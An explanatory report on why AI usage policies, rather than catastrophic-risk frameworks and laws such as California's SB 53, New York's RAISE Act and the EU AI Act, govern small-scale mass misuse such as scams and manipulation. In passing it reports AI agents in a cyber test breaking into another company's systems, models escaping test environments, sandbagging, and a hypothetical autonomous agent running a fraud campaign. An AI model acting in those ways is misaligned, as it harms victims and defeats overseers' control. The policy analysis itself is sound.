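# Small-scale AI misuse in large volume: why usage policies govern it and catastrophic-risk frameworks mostly do not

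## What is diffuse misuse, and which rules could govern it?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to guard against very different kinds of misuse. One person with some laboratory training might use a model to help make a biological weapon, and a single success could kill thousands of people. Thousands of others might use the same model to write messages that trick strangers into sending money. Many of those messages will go unanswered and none is a disaster on its own, but the losses from the ones that work add up.

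Developers address the weapon in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous enough. They address the scams in a usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model. A developer can withhold a model from the public under its safety framework, but it enforces its usage policy mostly after release, one account at a time.

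### What belongs to diffuse misuse

Diffuse misuse is harmful use of AI made up of many separate acts, each too small to count as a catastrophe. Fraud is the plainest example, but the term also covers disinformation (false material spread on purpose), election interference, harassment, and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). The use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts worked on. Systematic data on how common or serious these harms are remain limited. That gap matters more for scams than it would for a weapon, because the concern about scams rests on their combined harm.

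Bengio and colleagues classify these harms as malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The small size of each act, rather than bad intent, therefore sets diffuse misuse apart. Cybercrime falls only partly under the term, which covers thousands of small break-ins by unrelated criminals but not a single attack that shuts down a national power grid. The term also excludes accidents and cases where a model acts on its own against its instructions.

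The small acts may or may not be connected. A campaign is a set of related harmful acts that one operator runs towards one goal, such as posting ten thousand fake comments for a single client. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape public opinion. European rules use a broader label, harmful manipulation, for AI that distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Investigators can treat a campaign as a single case because there is one operator to find, whereas ten thousand strangers who each run their own small fraud have to be found separately.

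### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the whole sequence in one document, and biological weapons are the easiest example to follow. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds to the model it released that September.

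The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might use AI to do what, and how that would lead to severe harm. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it, or they can start with what models can do and ask where that could lead. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. One worry in OpenAI's threat model for biology is that terrorists without state backing will attack more often, using known biological agents.

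OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A novice means anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or when the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process without a person.

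Every model within the framework's scope then goes through automated tests before release. The biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what the model could do for someone who had got round the refusals. Experts may follow up with slower studies, some in real laboratories. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

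If it has, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each with a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works. The model might refuse dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Monitoring might catch a dangerous user in time. OpenAI might also limit access to people it has reason to trust.

The release decision comes last. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

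Other developers follow this pattern more loosely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and was published by METR, a research group that originally proposed such frameworks. All twelve include safeguards on release, but only nine have capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting a release. The most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. A minority of the frameworks include large-scale persuasion.

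The Frontier Model Forum calls the arrangement an "if-then" structure, in which certain precautions follow if a model gains a certain ability. This suits harms that have not happened yet, because precautions can begin before the first attack. It suits scams less well because any model that can write a polite business letter can write a fraudulent one, so there is no obvious new ability to test for. The damage from scams also depends heavily on how many people send them and how many messages they send.

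### What a usage policy does

A usage policy needs none of this. The developer prohibits certain uses and enforces the prohibition after release through refusals, detection and account bans. The staff and systems that detect, investigate and stop abuse are called trust and safety. Their detection and bans don't work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

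Usage policies and safety frameworks rely on some of the same tools. OpenAI lists user monitoring among its possible safeguards against severe harm, and developers also use monitoring to find scammers. But before OpenAI releases a model that crosses the biology threshold, it has to satisfy itself that its safeguards are good enough, a check that a usage policy alone does not require.

### Severity, marginal risk and aggregate harm

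Arguments about which rules should govern a harm tend to depend on three quantities. The first is the severity threshold, the amount of harm, in deaths or money, at which a framework or law treats a risk as severe or catastrophic. If the threshold is $1 billion, a cyberattack that costs $3 billion exceeds it, while a scam that empties one pensioner's savings account falls far below it.

Aggregate harm is the total from many separate acts over a stated period. If 400,000 people each lose $5,000 to scams in a year, the aggregate harm for that year is $2 billion, twice the imagined threshold. A single-incident rule counts only harm from one event, so the largest loss it would count in this example is $5,000. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, uses this kind of wording when it refers to deaths or losses "arising from a single incident".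 An aggregate rule needs a time limit because, without one, almost any steady harm would eventually exceed the threshold. A fraud that costs $50 million a year, for example, reaches $1 billion after twenty years.

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose a fraudster used to fool ten people with every ten thousand emails, and fools twelve after switching to an AI model. The marginal risk is the two extra victims, even though the model wrote the messages that fooled all twelve. Because fraud is much older than AI, the total harm from AI fraud can be very large while the marginal risk is small. Anyone who calls AI fraud a catastrophe therefore has to show both the total harm and how much of it AI added.

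The answer also depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can choose between a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and a moving one that includes whatever else is on the market, including rival models. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could handicap a careful developer whose competitors take fewer precautions. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add an increase too small to matter alone, but the increases compound. If five models in a row each make a scam 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, the success rate ends up 61 per cent higher. The Forum raises this as a worry about extreme risks, but it applies at least as well to scams, where small increases are normal.

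### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the original to 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises as limiting release or development according to the level of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers drew on industries such as nuclear energy and finance, and meant the frameworks to add scrutiny of the most severe risks on top of ordinary risk management. Ordinary risk management continued to cover most everyday abuse, though OpenAI's framework covered persuasion until 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted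 twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois has since approved a similar bill. All three require large developers to publish a catastrophic-risk framework. The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties on the most powerful models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these measures by the think tank CSIS, the heavier American proposals failed, while the ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. The companies' short list of risks seems to have carried over into the laws. The American state bills cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over AI. The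 European rules also cover large-scale manipulation.

### What a place in a framework changes

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a framework slowing a release. In early August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The framework doesn't account for the whole delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cyber test broke into another company's systems.

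Earlier cases involved biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards of this kind in June 2025, before its models reached the High threshold.

Fraud had no comparable part in the Astra launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, opens with the cyber threshold and the protections that followed from it. It mentions fraud once, in a remark that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor when carrying out tasks for a user. OpenAI measured this behaviour and could have delayed the model if the result had been bad, but it had set no threshold for fraud that would have obliged it to wait.

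Developers also take on reporting duties for the risks a framework covers. OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results in each category for major releases, along with its reasons for releasing the model. Developers that sign the European code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it is released, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In California and Illinois, a developer normally has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to CSIS.

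Frameworks may do little to constrain AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

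A framework can also include a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but defines capability tiers only for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

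## How much harm must one event cause before a framework or law applies?

California treats a risk from AI as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The European Union's AI Act sets no figure. For scams, two other conditions in the American laws often matter more than the figure. The harm must come from one incident, and the model must commit the fraud itself, without meaningful human oversight.

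The table compares the main definitions. It includes a bill that California's governor vetoed and two texts that legislators later replaced, because the changes affect whether a very large scam would count.

| Definition | Harm required | Must it come from one event? | How the harm must come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 draft | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million in damage | Cyberattack damage can add up over "multiple related incidents"; no rule for other crimes | A weapon of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a "serious or violent felony" that a model commits autonomously, or comparable grave harm |
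| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Expert help with such a weapon, a cyberattack that a model conducts or assists, crimes with "limited human intervention", or escape from control |
| California SB 53, in force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "a single incident" | Expert help with such a weapon, a cyberattack or listed crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escape from control |
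| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | No such rule | Such a weapon, or almost any deliberate or reckless crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human intervention" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure; "a significant impact on the Union market" | No such rule | A risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can spread "at scale" |
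| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people", or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage | Not specified | Not part of the definition |

### What California's law covers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full, determines which harms a developer's published framework must address. The developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the deaths or losses. The harm must be "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful oversight to commit a cyberattack or certain crimes,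 or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 makes the conduct a condition on the incident, so a risk must meet both the harm threshold and the conduct test to count as catastrophic. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary posted under the name tlevin, describes the law the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* mistakenly lists the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, even a $20 theft by an unsupervised model would be a catastrophic risk.

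The listed crimes are "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense". Theft by false pretense is a type of fraud that involves getting people to hand over money or property by lying to them, as most scams do. An investment scam run entirely by an AI agent could therefore qualify if it met the other conditions.

But most AI-assisted fraud so far involves people. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hundred convincing emails, picks the best ones and sends them is committing the fraud, with the model as a tool. SB 53 doesn't count the resulting loss, however large. The statute also doesn't define "meaningful" supervision. A fraudster who approves every message clearly supervises the model, while one who types a single instruction and collects the money a month later probably doesn't. Many operations would fall between these two cases.

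SB 53 narrows the definition further with three exclusions. It does not count risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, which is a limited marginal-risk test. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Money that scammers take should still count as a loss of property, since the statute defines property as "tangible or intangible".

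Disinformation and election interference fall much further outside the definition than fraud does. The definition covers only death, serious injury and loss of property, so a campaign that changed the result of an election would not qualify unless it also caused one of those harms. Even then, spreading false stories is not one of the listed crimes.

The single-incident rule applies to deaths as well as money. Suppose 60 unrelated blackmailers each used AI to threaten a different person, and all 60 victims killed themselves. The total would exceed the threshold of 50, but each death would be a separate incident.

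### How the American wording changed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, gives the bill's definition of "critical harm" at the time, which set a threshold of $500 million in damage. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the definition covered damage "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", so the damage from a gang's attacks on twenty hospitals in a month could be added together. A later version referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

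That draft was less likely to cover fraud. Crimes committed by a model itself counted only if they amounted to a "serious or violent felony". California law lists those felonies, and ordinary fraud is not among them. A scam could have qualified only under a final category of "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which would have been a strained reading. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year. His veto message criticised the bill's focus on the largest models and its lack of an empirical basis, but did not address how it added up harm.

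An early version of Wiener's later bill, SB 53, came closer to covering large frauds than anything California has enacted since. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, records a definition that covered more than $1 billion in damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a scheme can have many victims. The draft also listed "theft by deception" among the crimes and required only that the model act with "limited human intervention".

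By September, legislators had removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and replaced the condition of "limited human intervention" with a stricter one, no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. The July draft had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final law covers only attacks that the model carries out itself. Legislators also broadened the law by lowering the required number of deaths or serious injuries from 100 to 50.

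The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, records another late amendment, under which a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. If a fake news story cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the shareholders' losses would not bring the event within the definition.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was broader because it had no single-incident rule. It defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". This could happen through the model committing, without meaningful human intervention, almost any crime that involves intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Read literally, the text allowed losses from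 many separate crimes to count towards the $1 billion.

It also limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by another person. The developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have contested a claim about scams on each of these points.

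Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the first text and adopted California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the threshold of 50 people and theft by false pretence. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York no longer has a special test for harm inflicted by other people, but the new definition excludes most scams without one.

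### The European definition

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model.

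The European definition comes close to reversing California's rule, because it treats wide spread as part of what makes a risk systemic, while SB 53's definition excludes a loss spread across thousands of separate events. Because the European definition mentions society as a whole, it could also cover harm to elections and public debate, and the Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess.

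European officials can also consider how many people use a model when they decide whether to regulate it, and 10,000 registered business users are enough to suggest a large effect on the market. A model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, qualifies by default. The California committee's September analysis quotes this summary of the criteria from a working group that Newsom had appointed.

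Diffuse misuse still doesn't qualify automatically. A developer could argue that a small, old model writes a scam email just as well as the newest one, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument is weaker for a model that can hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once. Under the European definition, developers and regulators don't have to decide what counts as one incident, but they do have to decide how much harm is significant.

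### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar than any of the laws. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is at least a hundred times California's figure. The definition does not require a single event, so in principle small losses could add up to severe harm, but OpenAI gives no period over which to add them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does use the single-incident wording, so OpenAI has two thresholds for two purposes.

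The Frontier Model Forum's figure, "tens of billions of dollars", lies between California's and OpenAI's. In a July 2026 footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophe for its own policy. The framework that California requires from the company must still address the risks the state defines.

For comparison outside the AI industry, the UK government's National Risk Register grades emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on a five-level scale of impact. The highest level, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths or economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds. An event that caused 51 deaths or cost $1 billion (less than £1 billion) would be on the third level, "moderate". The Forum's figure is close to the Register's threshold for "catastrophic", and OpenAI's is higher.

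By this measure, California's threshold is low for something called catastrophic. Large frauds can exceed $1 billion, so that figure alone doesn't explain why the law doesn't cover scams. The conditions about the incident and the model's conduct are harder to meet.

### An invented scam worth $1.2 billion

In an invented case, scammers use a frontier model to take $3,000 from each of 400,000 people over one year, for a total of $1.2 billion. That exceeds the money threshold in all five American texts, including the drafts, but is far below the companies' figures. At $3,000 a victim, the scammers would need just over 333,000 victims to pass California's threshold, about 3.3 million to cause a $10 billion loss, and about 33 million to cause a $100 billion loss.

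Whether the American texts cover the loss depends on who runs the scams. The table shows three versions of the case with the same model, victims and total loss.

| Definition | People run the scams and use the model as a tool | One operator lets a model run the whole campaign | Thousands of unrelated operators each let a model run a small scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Almost certainly not | Probably not; fraud is not a "serious or violent felony" | Probably not |
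| SB 53, July 2025 draft | No | Yes, as one scheme | Probably not; there are thousands of schemes |
| SB 53 in force, and amended RAISE Act | No | Depends on what "single incident" means | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | No | Yes, if the developer's role passes the causation test | Arguably yes, with the same condition |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | No; too small | No; too small | No; too small |

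The middle column contains the difficult case. An operator gives an AI agent a goal and a bank account, then leaves it alone. The agent finds the victims, writes to them, answers their questions and collects the money. It is committing theft by false pretence without supervision, and it takes more than $1 billion in total. Whether the laws apply then depends on whether the thefts count as one incident or 400,000, and neither California nor New York defines "incident".

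A lawyer could argue that this was one incident because a single operator with a single plan started it with a single instruction. Counting each victim separately would also leave the words "theft by false pretense" with almost no effect, because hardly anyone has $1 billion to lose to fraud. Legislators presumably included the crime because they thought a model might commit it on a catastrophic scale.

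The history of the bill supports the opposite, narrower reading. The July draft listed "scheme" and "course of conduct" alongside "single incident", which suggests its drafters thought the three terms differed in meaning. Legislators then deleted the two that best describe a long fraud with many victims. SB 1047 had likewise distinguished a single incident from several related ones. On this reading, the words about false pretences would still cover an agent that tricked one bank or government agency into sending an enormous payment. In ordinary speech, few people would call a year of separate conversations with 400,000 strangers an incident. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, though the text is ambiguous.

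The doubt would disappear if the agent instead broke into a payment company one night and took $3,000 from each of the same 400,000 people. This cyberattack would clearly be one incident and would meet California's definition, although the victims would lose exactly as much as they did in the scam. SB 53 can therefore cover losses spread across many people, as long as they result from a single incident.

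The right-hand column describes purely diffuse misuse, in which thousands of strangers each run a small fraud. Only the first version of the RAISE Act could plausibly have applied to the total of their thefts. That version also set no time limit, so a popular model that added a little to fraud each year might eventually have crossed the harm threshold.

The answer affects what a developer must report to the government. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass is a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. From January, New York's deadline for that report is 72 hours. If the hypothetical scam is not a single incident, neither state requires the developer to report the $1.2 billion loss. The other reportable incidents are death or injury caused by stolen model parameters or by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer.

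But a broader definition would not make developers compensate victims. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. Developers can include risks in their frameworks that the laws don't cover, but they have a reason to be careful about doing so because they could be fined for breaking their own commitments.

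### Why legislators settled on a single incident

The California committee explained the high threshold more clearly than the word "single". In July 2025, when the draft still covered schemes, the committee wrote that "only the most dire situations are captured". It was following advice from Newsom's working group to focus on marginal risk. The committee argued that each ability on the list would once have required expert knowledge.

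That reasoning works well for biological weapons and fairly well for cyberattacks. It doesn't explain why fraud was included, since people with no expertise have always been able to lie for money. The committee also argued that models can now commit crimes with little or no human prompting, which earlier technologies could not do. This argument fits fraud better, and it helps explain why legislators counted theft by an unsupervised model but not theft by a person using a chatbot. But it gives no reason to treat one large theft differently from many small ones.

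By September, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's list of changes includes "narrowing and refining various definitions", weaker penalties and the removal of independent audits. It does not mention the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" or give a reason for it. The document summarises catastrophic risks as "events" that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

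Opponents had asked for a tighter definition. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 2 September version, reports a complaint from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress that the definition of catastrophic risk is vague and lacks "clear and objective thresholds". The group's examples concern the likelihood of harm and the evasion of human control, not schemes. The deletion was most plausibly part of a general effort to reduce what the bill covered. New York's legislators then copied the result to bring their law into line with California's.

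A single-incident rule makes harm easier for a developer to assess. A team can take a specific scenario, such as an attack on a payment network, and estimate whether the damage could exceed $1 billion. Without the rule, the team would have to forecast the total harm caused by millions of customers, most of whom it knows little about. A company with a very popular model might also cross the threshold because of its sales, even if its safeguards were better than a smaller rival's.

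It is less clear how the rule applies to large campaigns, because nobody has said where one incident stops and the next begins. New York may be able to fix this more easily than California. Its Department of Financial Services can make regulations to implement the RAISE Act, according to DWT, and could use that power to explain how to count connected frauds. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer to the legislature, but its duties under SB 53 do not include reviewing the definition of catastrophic risk.

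Investigators can also establish the cause of harm more easily when there is only one incident. After an attack on one company, they can examine the computers involved, identify the model and ask its developer for records. For 400,000 unrelated scams, they would have to find out which model each scammer used and judge whether each victim would have paid anyway. Some scammers would have used several models, or an open-weight model that leaves no records with its developer.

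This is a good reason for caution in a law that holds developers responsible for damage. The first version of RAISE prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers needed to know which harms a court might attribute to them. The reason is weaker for SB 53, which mainly requires developers to explain how they assess risks and to report serious incidents. A developer can estimate how much its model adds to fraud across a population without tracing every stolen dollar, much as a health agency can estimate deaths from air pollution without naming the factory responsible for each one.

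## Where do developers' documents place disinformation, manipulation and fraud?

Since 2023, developers have both added disinformation and manipulation to their safety frameworks and removed them. OpenAI made persuasion a separate category, dropped it sixteen months later, and then listed harmful manipulation in a second document that it wrote to comply with the law. Google set a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Anthropic leaves these harms to its Usage Policy instead of covering them in its main policy. None of these three companies gives fraud its own category in these documents, but Meta's 2025 framework lists large-scale scams among its catastrophes.

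### OpenAI's persuasion category

The trial version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through fixed text or live conversation. OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information) in this category.

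According to the text in AGORA's archive, OpenAI was largely concerned that models would make persuasive content cheap to produce. Very persuasive material, such as a polished podcast or a face-to-face conversation with a campaigner, is rare because it takes people a lot of work. A model could make any content up to its own level of persuasiveness almost free to produce. OpenAI therefore rated models on how persuasive their content was, but it expected much of the harm to come from the amount of content people could suddenly afford to produce, which is close to diffuse misuse.

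The category had four levels. The last column of the table applies to a model's rating after OpenAI had added safeguards.

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | What OpenAI expected | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible effect | Release it |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, and typical scams | Release it |
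| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither release it nor develop it further |

Scams appear at the Medium level for persuasion, where OpenAI could still release a model. OpenAI compared the effect of such a model to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". It expected a Medium model to significantly help ordinary scammers, and decided in advance that this would not be a reason to withhold the model. OpenAI later rated some of its models Medium for persuasion.

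The gap between Medium and High was also wide. A model as convincing as a gifted con artist would presumably have stayed at Medium, because it would be more persuasive than a random person but far less persuasive than someone who can change the mind of a whole country. In practice, persuasion had to reach a political scale before it could stop a release, however much money a less persuasive model helped people steal.

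In the trial version, OpenAI planned to keep a scorecard with a current rating for each category and to update it partly from the misuse it observed. A wave of successful scams could therefore have led staff to reconsider a model's rating. But the rating levels were defined by what a model could do, not by how much damage people had already done with it.

### Where persuasion went in 2025

OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by continuing to investigate misuse of its products, including influence operations.

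None of these measures is a capability threshold. The Model Spec guides how a model responds to a request, the limits on campaigning are rules for customers, and investigators look for abuse of products already in use. If OpenAI trained a model that was far more persuasive than any before it, these measures would affect how the model behaved and who could use it for what, but they wouldn't oblige OpenAI to delay the release.

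The examples in the announcement are also all political. The 2023 version named scams under persuasion, but the announcement doesn't specify where they belong now. OpenAI's misuse investigations can cover scams, since influence operations are only one example of what investigators look for.

OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its five new criteria for a tracked risk, which include that the harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the "Research Categories", which the second version of the framework introduced for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It commits to developing threat models and tests for the risks in these categories, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The five listed risks include nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly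 on a test.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more neutral, suggesting to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators instead of a core risk of its models.

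### How European rules brought manipulation back

Thirteen months later, on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) listed the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is both the framework that California requires under SB 53 and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the category comes from the EU's Code.

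The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

To meet this duty, signatories must analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and explain their reasoning in a report on each model. A line in a usage policy isn't enough. The evidence can include tests, outside research and monitoring after release. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the report needs an update. A serious incident can also prompt an update, so a sufficiently damaging influence operation might lead OpenAI to reassess a model.

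OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation keeps the idea of strategic distortion but gives only political examples: influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. A scammer who uses a model to deceive a hundred thousand pensioners could arguably fall under the European wording, which covers deception of large populations, but fits less easily into OpenAI's list.

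OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still developing a way to assess the fourth category, manipulation. When it decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable for release, it compares the model with the risk tiers for each category, except manipulation, which has none. Staff can check, for example, whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without help, but they have no equivalent description of manipulation to compare it with.

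OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and in principle this covers manipulation. But without a tier for manipulation, outsiders can't tell how persuasive a model would have to be for OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, so the category's return has changed what it must assess and report more than how it responds to an influence operation.

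OpenAI now has two frameworks, and manipulation is the one risk category in the newer document that has no counterpart in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and applies the relevant parts of it in the newer document.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wanted an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

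The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves out persuasion, appears to remain in force. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. Its list of *Safety* posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 contains no replacement.

The announcements give little reason to expect persuasion to return. The August plan covers how OpenAI monitors models during training, makes them behave as intended, and keeps them out of systems they shouldn't access. The September guidelines cover structured safety arguments for training runs. These changes respond to models that broke out of their test environments, which is a different problem from customers using a model to mislead voters.

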